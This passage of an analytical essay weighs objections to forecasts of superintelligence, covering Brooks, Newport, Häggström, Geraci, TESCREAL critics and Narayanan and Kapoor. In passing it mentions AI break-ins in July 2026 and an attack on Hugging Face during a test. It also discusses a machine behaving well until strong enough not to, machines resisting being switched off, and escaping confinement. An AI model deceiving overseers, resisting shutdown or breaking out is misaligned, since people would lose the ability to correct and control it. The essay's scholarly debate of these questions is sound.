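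An exponential trend can fail because it reaches a physical limit, because customers don't need any more, or because it was never exponential. Brooks illustrates the second case with a chart he once used to impress sponsors. The memory in a $400 iPod went from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 20, 40, 80 and then 160 in 2007. On that trend, a 2017 iPod would have had about 160,000 gigabytes. The best one had 128, because by 2007 an iPod could already hold any reasonable person's music collection.

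Brooks puts AI in the last group. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had taken thirty years to succeed, and he called its success "an isolated event". No physical process like the halving of charge guarantees that another will follow on schedule. This is a good reason to distrust a smooth curve of AI progress drawn far into the future. It is a weaker objection to Kurzweil's curve for the price of computing, which never depended on one kind of chip. It is also hard to say how much programming or medical research would be enough, whereas a music lover eventually has enough songs.

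The sixth mistake is to imagine the future as films portray it, with one startling invention in an otherwise familiar world. In *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, the detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call an android who can pass for human. Brooks thinks people who fear superintelligence make the same mistake. He argues that long before an evil superintelligence exists, there will be really grumpy machines, then belligerent ones somewhat less intelligent than a superintelligence, and people will have changed both the machines and the world in response.

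The break-ins of July 2026 partly fit this picture, since they were a warning from machines that are far from superintelligent. But Brooks assumes that the last stages won't go by very quickly, and Good argued that they might. Early warnings also don't help much with Bostrom's worry about a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough not to. Brooks answers that any machine able to outwit human society would understand the trouble it was causing. It probably would, but under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that understanding need not change its goal.

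The last mistake Brooks describes is assuming that people will put new technology to use as soon as it exists. In years of visiting factories, he has seen them running Windows 3.0, released in 1990. Even new factories use a type of controller that dates from 1968, and technicians still program it as if it were a network of 24-volt relays. One large manufacturer of this equipment told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. The US Air Force expects to fly B-52 bombers of a type introduced in 1961 until at least 2040. So Brooks calls it a "nutty fantasy" that an AI could take over the world's industry to make paperclips, because people will still be working on the wiring for decades.

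This is strong evidence against any forecast that robots will replace most manual workers within ten years, but not against an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, where the researchers, the product and most of the tools are software. Brooks himself notes that the cost of deploying new code is close to zero.

### The four time scales

Nine years later, Brooks developed the last of these points into a general scheme. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published on 1 August 2026, he distinguishes four processes that people tend to treat as one.

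| Process | How long it takes | Brooks's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 to 20 years from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from the first model of a neuron in 1943 to the success of deep learning in 2012 |
| Hype | No fixed length, but about a year for "AI agents" | San Francisco buses carried no advertisements for agents in mid-2025; a year later most of their AI advertisements were for agents |
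| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix, begun in 1969, and its free successor Linux, begun in 1991, which Microsoft adopted only in 2012 |
| Change to the whole economy | More than 50 years of continuous use at scale | Electricity in homes, air travel, shipping containers |

Brooks thinks people go wrong by jumping from one row to another. Once an idea works in the laboratory, there is often a rush to improve it, with a major refinement every six months or so, and onlookers expect the economy to change at the same speed. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. In 2026 Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. The night before he wrote the essay, he took a Waymo home, but it dropped him off somewhere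 else after he had spent more than 20 minutes on a call with customer support.

A reader asked Brooks whether the cycles were getting shorter, so that generative AI might become commonplace in ten years when the car had taken 50. Brooks told the reader, "You are wrong." He called this the "this time is different" mistake and said people had made it about every technology in his essay. He also said the reader wanted to be alive at a special moment, like someone expecting the return of Jesus.

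It was a poor answer to a sensible question. Brooks could have settled whether the cycles are shortening by comparing the lengths of older and newer ones, but he didn't, and the questioner's motives have no bearing on the answer. The comparison would be difficult because the result depends on when each cycle is taken to begin and end. A commenter on his 2017 essay thought cars had displaced horse-drawn carriages in less than two decades. ChatGPT's early growth suggests that some software now spreads far faster than Linux did, though trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a business around one.

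The research row also matters less than it seems to for forecasts that depend on language models, because those models already exist, after what Brooks counts as sixty years of development. His figure of 10 to 20 years would apply if superintelligence needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

### Self-improvement in place of a design

In his 2017 essay, Brooks argued that the singularity was remote because no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student could after a month of a first programming course. This argument has aged very badly. People can still dispute what counts as "understanding", but no test suited to a first-month student would distinguish that student from today's AI agents. Brooks offered the gap as a measure of how far off self-improving AI was, and it closed in under a decade.

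Brooks had better evidence about copying brains. Biologists had known the full wiring of a tiny worm, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, for some thirty years, yet people working on a simulation of the worm estimated that they were not yet halfway there. Brooks suggested that anyone hoping to upload themselves would have to wait a couple of centuries. The slow progress counts against Kurzweil's original route to human-level AI, but not against language models.

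Newport restated the objection in September 2026, when AI could clearly program. He argues that no one knows how to build a superintelligence, that it may not be possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. AI companies expect their models to solve the remaining problems by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls this a "warmed-over version" of a trope that futurists have repeated since Good's paper, and a rhetorical crutch that lets them avoid the technical details.

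The age of an idea is not evidence against it, since people discussed flying machines for centuries before they built one. Newport's complaint about missing details is much stronger. Anyone who answers that "the models will figure it out" is hoping a process will work without saying what the models would have to discover. But Newport also writes that superintelligence, if it is possible, is "many, many key technical innovations away", without naming them. If nobody knows how to build superintelligence, nobody can count the innovations still needed. A commenter under Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* added that if language models fall short, researchers will look for another approach that works.

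Michael I. Jordan, one of the founders of modern machine learning, takes a similar view to Newport's. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he summarised Hinton's case for superintelligence in four steps: people have worked out how the brain learns, they can reproduce it in silicon, they can make as many copies as they like, and the copies can pool what they learn and so improve exponentially. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan said. That is too sweeping, because AI companies already run many copies of the same model, but the first and last steps are the doubtful ones.

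Newport and Jordan also agree that the attack on Hugging Face resulted from a reckless experiment by OpenAI. Jordan says that chemical engineers never allowed explosions just to see how bad they could get. On this view, the danger is real, but it comes from careless engineers and calls for ordinary safety rules.

In his 2016 talk, Cegłowski gave two technical reasons for doubting that AI could improve itself. He said that AI was succeeding because companies trained fairly simple networks on enormous amounts of data, and that the trained networks were too opaque to offer any place to "recursively tweak". He also compared self-improvement to brain surgery, saying he could not find the part of his own brain that was good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he was the greatest neurosurgeon in history. MIRI answered that software differs from brains in this respect, because a program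 that found a quicker way to do its arithmetic could install the change and restart, or write an improved copy of itself.

Recent results support MIRI, at least on a small scale. The software developer Martin Fowler describes a paper in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify what a network had been trained to do from its raw numbers. It could also write small game-playing networks from scratch that beat networks trained by ordinary trial and error for 100 million steps. So a trained network is not quite the sealed box that Cegłowski described, though these game-playing networks are still far simpler than a model like GPT-6 Astra.

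Self-improvement is also no longer just a theme for futurists. *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) profiles the head of Recursive, a company valued at $4.65 billion. That valuation reflects investors' hopes and does not show that the method works. But Socher is an engineer who shares Newport's dislike of science fiction. He has no patience with predictions of doom and complains of "sci-fi scenarios that are sometimes now disguised as research". It is hard to keep calling self-improvement a rhetorical device when someone like him is trying to build it.

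Cegłowski ended by suggesting that the study of the mind is where alchemy was in the seventeenth century, a comparison that is better than the use he made of it. The alchemists were careful experimenters, but they lacked the instruments to find what mattered and gave far too much attention to mercury. He points out that physicists eventually did turn base metals into gold. The gold was radioactive, and the same knowledge let them make a metal that can destroy a city with two handfuls. The alchemists were wrong about nearly all the details, but what they were looking for turned out to be more powerful than they had imagined.

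### Whether anyone can foresee an invention

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, of Stockholm University, has put the objection in its most general form. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes the argument at length from a video. It concerns only those forecasts of doom in which AI becomes cleverer than people, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The claim that this is likely by 2030 depends on machines building machines cleverer than themselves.
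2. Nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to do that.
3. People cannot say because they do not know how to build such machines either. If they did, they would already have built them.
4. The claim is therefore "purely speculative", and there is no rational basis for concern.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works at the same institute for futures studies as Hattiangadi, replies that the argument proves too much. It applies to any technology that does not exist yet, because if people knew every detail of how to build it, they would already have built it. By the same reasoning, economists would have no rational basis for forecasting growth, since they expect most of it to come from new technology.

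Häggström's best example is nuclear power. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right to dismiss the idea, and the August 1939 letter from Einstein and Szilard warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons was baseless because no such weapon existed. Häggström adds that waiting to see what works is a good policy only when people survive their failures and can learn from them.

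Häggström is right that the conclusion does not follow. A claim can be speculative and still deserve concern, particularly if being wrong would do great harm. But his example shows less about AI than he suggests. By August 1939 experimenters had split the uranium nucleus and detected the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs, so the letter rested on a demonstrated mechanism. Forecasters of superintelligence are closer to Szilard's position in 1933, when he had an idea but no material that would make it work. Other inventors had confident plans that failed. Brooks mentions Hyperloop, a scheme for very fast travel through tubes, whose companies have all closed.

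Step 2 has a weakness that Häggström does not mention. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of designing them in detail, so they often cannot name the operations the systems will carry out. The programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not have beaten Lee themselves or written down the moves that would. They knew how to train a system to play better than they could. Nobody has shown that the same approach would produce something cleverer than people at everything, but being unable to list the operations doesn't show that it would fail.

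Hattiangadi also questions what such training produces. In a 2025 seminar called *Artificial General Intelligence*, she argued that intelligent behaviour is not enough for human-like intelligence, and that the likely result in the near future is an "ersatz-AGI" that mimics it without any capacity for moral action. She may well be right, but that is not reassuring, because a program that mimics a skilled hacker can still break into a computer, and most people would prefer any program able to do that to have some capacity for moral action.

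The engineering objection still holds, but only against predicted dates. If a forecast depends on discoveries that nobody can describe, nobody can say how long they will take, and "likely by 2030" needs much better support than general faith in self-improvement. The objection cannot show that the probability is low, because Rutherford's ignorance of a method was no evidence that none existed.

Brooks has recently moved towards this more modest position. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (November 2026), he credits neural networks and trial-and-error learning with "tremendous success after success", where in 2017 he had seen an isolated event. He says that nobody knows how far these methods can go, and compares them to steam power. Steam engines first pumped water out of coal mines, in 1712, and later drove factories, trains, ocean-going ships and, from 1884, electricity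 generators. Around 1900, steam stopped being the answer to new problems. Petrol engines replaced it in cars, and it was never any use for aeroplanes. Brooks intends this as a warning that today's methods will also stop solving new problems, and they probably will. But steam kept solving them for nearly two hundred years, much longer than today's methods would have to for the forecasts of superintelligence to come true.

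## The objection that AI forecasts repeat religious and utopian stories

Brooks was being rude when he compared a hopeful reader to someone awaiting the return of Jesus, but scholars of religion have made the same comparison carefully. They argue that the best-known AI forecasts follow the plot of Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world. Critics of the technology industry add that the people telling this story gain money and influence from it. Both groups rely on evidence about the forecasters, not the machines, so they can make their case without knowing whether anyone could build a superintelligence. For the same reason, it is hard to draw conclusions from their evidence about what AI will do.

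### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The writers felt alienated from the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same elements in popular books by two engineers, Kurzweil and Hans Moravec. Moravec, a pioneer of mobile robots, set out in *Mind Children* (1988) much of the vision that Kurzweil later made famous.

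Good people suffer because of forces of evil in the ancient texts, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil see the trouble with the present world as the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) quotes Moravec's complaint that the worst thing about a person's death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function".

In these forecasts, cyberspace takes the place of the new world promised in religious stories. Moravec expected thinking machines to spread through the universe in a "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil wrote of the universe "waking up". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, also find a parallel to the thousand-year reign of Christ that comes before the final destruction of the earth. In the AI version, technology first creates a paradise on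 earth and later eliminates biological life.

Uploading provides the purified bodies, since a mind copied into a machine would be free of illness and could make spare copies of itself. It would live in a robot at first, but Kurzweil thought that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Both men also expected future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. The forecasts keep the certainty of the religious stories too, but base it on evolution and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns instead of God's plan.

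The parallel is close, and Kurzweil does not hide it. He has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion. But Geraci's three elements fit other forecasters much less well. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would kill everyone, so no one would survive to live in a new world or a new body.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies a longer pattern to pessimistic forecasts, with six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuers are the researchers who work out how to align a superintelligence. This pattern fits more forecasts because it is more general. Thelot's example of a non-religious rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Astronomers do search for dangerous asteroids, and a warning about one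 could be correct and still match every stage of the pattern.

Geraci compares the West with Japan to show that religion influences what people expect of machines. Shinto and Buddhist traditions in Japan allow objects to be sacred. Shinto priests held rituals when some factories introduced industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them". The hope of escaping the body took hold mainly in the West. Engineers in both places had similar machines, so the contrast suggests that this hope did not come from the technology alone. This is only one comparison, though, and Geraci says the Japanese case needs considerably more data.

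Geraci's account of research funding is more concrete. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology research bill that became law in 2003. Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending in the field. A congressional committee discussed the singularity in a 2007 report on nanotechnology. William Bainbridge, who directed a programme at the National Science Foundation, helped found a group that hoped to make mind uploading possible. Google helped pay for Singularity University, which opened on a NASA site with Kurzweil's books as textbooks. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

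Officials and investors were clearly listening. But Kurzweil was one advocate among several, and Geraci does not try to separate his effect on the nanotechnology budget from theirs. He also found that the influence was limited, since most robotics research does not depend on these promises. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these promises. He considers the influence important whether or not the predictions are accurate.

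### The TESCREAL argument

One of Geraci's critics, Syed Mustafa Ali, objected that his analysis left out the history and politics of race and colonialism, as Geraci and Robinson acknowledge. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres put that politics at the centre. In a 2024 paper they grouped transhumanism and six other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. The other six are:

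- Extropianism, a branch of transhumanism whose followers want to settle space and become new kinds of beings.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism, which in its modern form is nearly the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism, here meaning a community Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
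- Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas drive the race to build AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarizes four features that Gebru and Torres think the seven movements share. First, the movements descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, because eugenicists first developed transhumanism. Second, their beliefs about humanity's ultimate fate include both a paradise and a doom. Third, discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ, are widespread in them. Fourth, they have great influence, partly because current and former billionaires have given them tens of billions of dollars. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that talk of "safety" and "benefiting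 humanity" helps AGI's builders evade accountability.

Torres makes the bluntest comparison to religion. Torres writes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig, that a group of twentieth-century atheists felt the lack of the meaning, purpose and hope that religion gives people, and so invented a replacement.

Brennan gives the fullest reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), while conceding part of the objection. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will do much to shape it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But people can share some assumptions without sharing an ideology. Many effective altruists worry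 about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy.

As for religion, Brennan points out that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If working together for a better world counts as religion, Brennan is in favour of it. On this view, the real disagreement is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years.

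This is right about short-range forecasts. People don't need a theory about the moral importance of future generations to object to dying in 2036. Longtermism matters more when the risk is tiny or distant, because it gives people a reason to care that they would otherwise lack.

Others object to the grouping itself. James Hughes, who directs a transhumanist institute, and the researcher Eli Sennesh wrote a reply whose title begins with "Conspiracy Theories", as listed by Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* argues that anyone can discredit any idea by inventing a group that includes it and some bad things.

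That point defeats the argument from guilt by association, but Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on the acronym or the history of eugenics. In their paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they write that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific purpose by standard methods, whereas nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. AI companies do test their models for particular dangers, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during one of those tests, which gives the argument some support. This view puts Gebru and Torres closer to Yudkowsky, since they all think nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research.

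*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), an overview of AI speculation by an artist and scholar in Belgrade, combines the religious and political objections. Grba repeats an earlier critic's test of replacing the word "superintelligence" in a story with "magic", "miracle" or "deity", and says the meaning usually does not change.

Vinge's claim that no one could confine a superhuman machine still works quite well after the change, since a demon would also find a way out that nobody had thought of. Good's argument fails the test because his step about designing machines has no counterpart for miracles. The test therefore helps find where a forecaster has stopped describing a mechanism, but it does not discredit every argument that mentions superintelligence.

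Grba also shares Gold's objection that such forecasts have no base rate, and concludes that most AI speculation has no legitimacy in policy. That doesn't follow, because without precedents nobody can show that the risk is small either. Grba cites the crimes of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was sentenced to 25 years for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. His conviction gives good reason to check where a movement's money comes from, but it has no bearing on whether machines can improve themselves.

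### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Scholars in the sociology of expectations study what happens when people believe a forecast, and mostly leave aside whether it is accurate. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, summarises their central finding that a promise about a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. In AI, this feedback loop starts when a company leader predicts AGI and investors who believe it pay for more computers. Ambitious researchers join the company, and its models improve. The improvement then looks like evidence for the original prediction, and the company can raise more money.

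In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it was raising up to $40 billion to pursue AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls this the largest funding round a private technology start-up had ever had. Ordinary hype concerns a particular product and collapses if the product disappoints, whereas "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so almost nothing in the present can refute it. Because the goal is vague, investors with different hopes can all support it. People disagree about what AGI means, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it would make money, although OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define it as a system that earns at least $100 billion in profit.

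This explains well how investors could put so much money into something nobody had defined, but it is less convincing as an account of AI progress. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as almost entirely speculative and says that deep hype often delivers no tangible progress. The 2026 advances in programming and mathematics show that investors paid for real abilities, whether or not those abilities amount to AGI.

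Some of the forecasts in the same paper also have dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was an even chance of AGI by 2028. People will soon be able to check this forecast if they can agree on a definition of AGI. The theory itself is harder to check, because it is difficult to think of a forecast about AGI that would count against it. Belsunces Gonçalves counts promises of paradise and warnings of extinction as deep hype, along with claims that AGI is near and claims that it is distant.

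Barkett looks more closely at how company leaders make such promises, by comparing two essays from the autumn of 2024: Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman's has about a thousand words and reads like a prophecy, while Amodei's is ten times as long and reads more like science. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

1. The writer disowns the role of prophet, or at least admits to some doubt, and then prophesies anyway. Amodei complains about leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the defeat of most diseases and perhaps a permanent victory for liberal democracy.
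2. The writer makes AGI seem like the natural next step in history. Altman sums up decades of competing research and investment in the words "deep learning worked", as if nobody had chosen to pay for it.
3. The writer admits a risk and quickly moves past it. Altman answers the fear of lost jobs by observing that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
4. The writer makes the company seem indispensable without mentioning its competitors, revenue or investors.

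Barkett argues that rivals have good reason to sound different, so the similarity must come partly from their companies' position. That is plausible, but two essays are not much evidence, and Barkett does not compare them with essays by people who don't run AI companies. A retired scientist excited about AI might also make the first three moves. Barkett is also rather hard on Amodei, whose list of bottlenecks is more than a rhetorical concession because it rules out the fastest versions of the forecast. Barkett acknowledges that the study has no evidence about whether the essays persuaded anyone.

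Véliz turns this suspicion into questions anyone can ask about a prediction. Who is making it, and might their social circle have blinded them? Do they stand to gain money or fame? Who benefits if people believe it? Is it based on data, and if so, what kind? She thinks many predictions contain veiled orders. An executive who says his product will change the world wants people to buy it, and one who says it is terrifying may want the power to control it. As an example of the second case, Grba describes leading companies that warn about AGI and then argue that only the prominent developers should be licensed to build it.

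Véliz's questions have mixed answers for the warnings of September 2026. Coxon's lost shares make greed an unlikely motive, but many of the people around him shared his fears. Hubinger still works for a company that might benefit from seeming both powerful and responsible. Neither of them had data on extinction. The questions about motive help a listener decide how far to trust a forecaster, especially one who offers nothing else to go on, but the question about data matters for every forecaster.

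The sociology of expectations also supports sceptics less than they might think. If belief in a forecast brings in the money needed to make it come true, the forecast is more likely to be right, even if its author only wanted to raise funds. But funding can't make an impossible forecast come true, and unkept promises can lead funders to cut support. Bender (2026) recounts that governments cut AI funding heavily in the United States after a critical report in 1966 and in Britain after another in 1973, because researchers had shown great enthusiasm but produced poor results.

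Most people who warn of extinction, by contrast, hope to be wrong. If governments believed Yudkowsky and stopped attempts to build a superintelligence, his forecast would have helped prevent what it described. But a warning can also make the technology sound so powerful that investors and generals want it sooner.

### When an origin discredits a belief

Thelot states openly a conclusion that other critics often leave implicit. Because AI warnings resemble older prophecies, Thelot writes, they are "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as expressions of ancient anxieties. Philosophers call this sort of reasoning a debunking argument. Set out in full, it has four steps:

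1. People believe a forecast because of some process, such as absorbing stories about the end of the world or hoping to get rich.
2. That process would have produced the same belief whether or not the forecast was true.
3. They have no other good reason to believe it.
4. Their belief is therefore unsupported, and they should give it up unless they find better evidence.

Even when all the steps hold, the argument doesn't show that the forecast is false. Suppose a woman dreams that a bridge is about to collapse. People have such dreams whether or not the bridges are sound, so hers gives her no reason to avoid the bridge, though it may still be about to fall. If the dream worries her enough to call an engineer, and the engineer finds deep cracks in the supports, step 3 no longer holds. Ignoring the engineer because a dream prompted the inspection would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which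 means rejecting a claim solely because of its origin.

The parallels that Geraci and Thelot describe support only step 1, and they do not fully establish it. Two stories can be alike without one coming from the other, and almost any account of a huge change will include a flawed present, a crisis and a new order. The case for inheritance is good for Kurzweil and Moravec, because the match is detailed and Kurzweil uses religious language himself. It is weaker for someone like Gowers, who once dismissed the extinction forecast and took it more seriously after working through the arguments.

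One way to test step 2 is to see whether forecasters change their minds when the evidence changes. Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045 for two decades, although neither hardware nor software developed as he had expected. Because the reasoning behind the dates has changed so many times while the dates have not, they do not seem to depend much on it. But many other forecasters moved their dates for human-level AI after they saw what language models could do, as people do when evidence affects their beliefs.

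Step 3 has to be checked separately for each claim, even when the same person makes several. Debunking works well against the promise that machines will resurrect the dead. The wish for this is ancient and strong, people would probably hope for it whatever the state of technology, and nobody has demonstrated any part of it. Debunking fails against the claim that AI agents can do a day's programming, because anyone can test that. The extinction forecast falls in between. It is supported by no data, but there are arguments for it, such as Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. Resembling the Book of Revelation doesn't make those arguments wrong, so a critic has to find a mistake in them.

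Critics have a better argument from history, which does not commit the genetic fallacy. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates predicted for the end of the world. All the dates that have passed were wrong. That is a base rate of a kind, and it should make people suspicious of anyone who announces a date. But no list compiled by living people could include a correct prediction of human extinction, so the perfect record of failure is weaker evidence than it appears. Most of the predictions also came from religious traditions, and the failure of a method based on scripture is little evidence against forecasts made in other ways.

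In a 2018 essay for CenSAMM, a British centre for the study of apocalyptic movements, Geraci wrote that the religious parallels call the promised machines into question, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he added that Kurzweil and Moravec point to real achievements, and that technological progress is "quantifiable", which he thought at least more promising than a vision in the night. His main doubt was about the gap between the evidence and the conclusion. Kurzweil was then leading a team at Google that built a tool to suggest quick replies to emails, and Geraci thought this was a very long way from godlike machines.

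The gap has narrowed since 2018, and forecasters now have measurements that no prophet had. Still, data help a forecast only if they concern the thing it predicts, as the history of CenSAMM illustrates. The centre grew out of the Panacea Society, a religious community that believed the Garden of Eden had been in the English town of Bedford. Geraci and Robinson describe how the society posted squares of linen to thousands of people, who used them to make healing water and were asked only to report back. It built up a vast archive of letters, but letters about people's health could not show that Jesus was about to return, and the last member died in 2012, still waiting for him. AI forecasters are in a much better position because AI's skill at programming is clearly relevant to building better AI, though it is much less relevant to whether AI would want to kill anyone.

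Sceptics have interests and inherited stories too. Véliz offers an "antidote to the hype" in a newsletter with paid subscriptions, and says that the September warnings brought her dozens of press requests. Her own questions are meant to uncover facts like these, though they are no reason to think she is wrong. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, traces hostility to AI safety and technological progress to an older defence of the traditional humanities, which moved from the political right to the left after the Second World War and the upheavals of 1968. Gebru and Torres make the same kind of argument with eugenics, and neither argument proves much about who is right.

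In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres also writes that if technology keeps developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if". Elsewhere, Torres calls for humility and "attunement to nature". A corrupt world, a coming apocalypse and a return to harmony with the animals are parts of a very old story. Torres may still be right about the catastrophe, but finding out requires examining the technologies.

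## The view that AI will change much, but slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are mostly interested in what happens to a technology after its invention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argued that AI resembles electricity and the internet. They call such technologies "normal" even when their effects are enormous. They complain that utopian and apocalyptic forecasters both treat AI as something like a separate species.

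In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They consider this the median outcome but don't assign it a probability, and they don't try to predict what comes afterwards. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict computers.

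### From invention to everyday use

Brooks's four time scales distinguish laboratory work from economic change by how long each process takes. Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on what slows each stage down. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divided the path from laboratory to economy into four stages and suggested how to measure each one.

| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
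|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Models can do a task but not reliably | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

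The step from models to products is easy to underestimate. A model that passes the bar exam has a real ability, but Narayanan points out that lawyers do not answer bar exam questions all day. A model that sometimes invents court cases is not reliable enough for a law firm.

Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can hurt people. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of much faster change, quotes the essay's evidence at length. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals had reason to be wary of anything newer. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests, but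 in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Slow adoption can also slow the technology. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, which it could do because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which supplied data to improve the software further. That took two decades because a bad version could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of the most valuable knowledge, including knowledge of drugs and economic policy, is slow to acquire because it requires experiments on people.

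The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because the software learned inefficiently, and future AI need not have the same weakness. This is a good answer about driving, but it is weaker for medicine, because even if a more efficient learner needed fewer patients in a drug trial, it would still have to wait to see whether they got better.

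Organisations are often the slowest to adapt to a new technology. Air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems this causes have become obvious. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that the profession is now on course to grow for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular task. If so, correctly predicting AI's abilities would not have been enough to predict the demand for radiologists.

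The limit on invention is the least convincing of the four. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI researchers herd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades, and that this may hold back new ideas. That may be true, but the popular idea of recent years has kept producing better models.

### Superintelligence as a basis for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent because nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. The AI Futures Project replies with a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, since a snake may be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than both. The reply is fair, because people can disagree about many comparisons of intelligence and still recognise a very large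 difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that greater intelligence would help only a little with most real tasks, unlike chess, where computers can calculate far beyond any human. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at these tasks, and that skilled people with good tools are already close to the limit. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

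The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit on forecasting accuracy should lie at the level of today's best people. Professional pundits might have seemed to mark that limit in 1980, before the political scientist Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate estimates, who did better. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly allowed for such improvement by comparing AI with teams of people who use simple automated tools. A contest between such teams and AI could test the prediction, but a tie would fit both views, because AI would have to match people before surpassing them.

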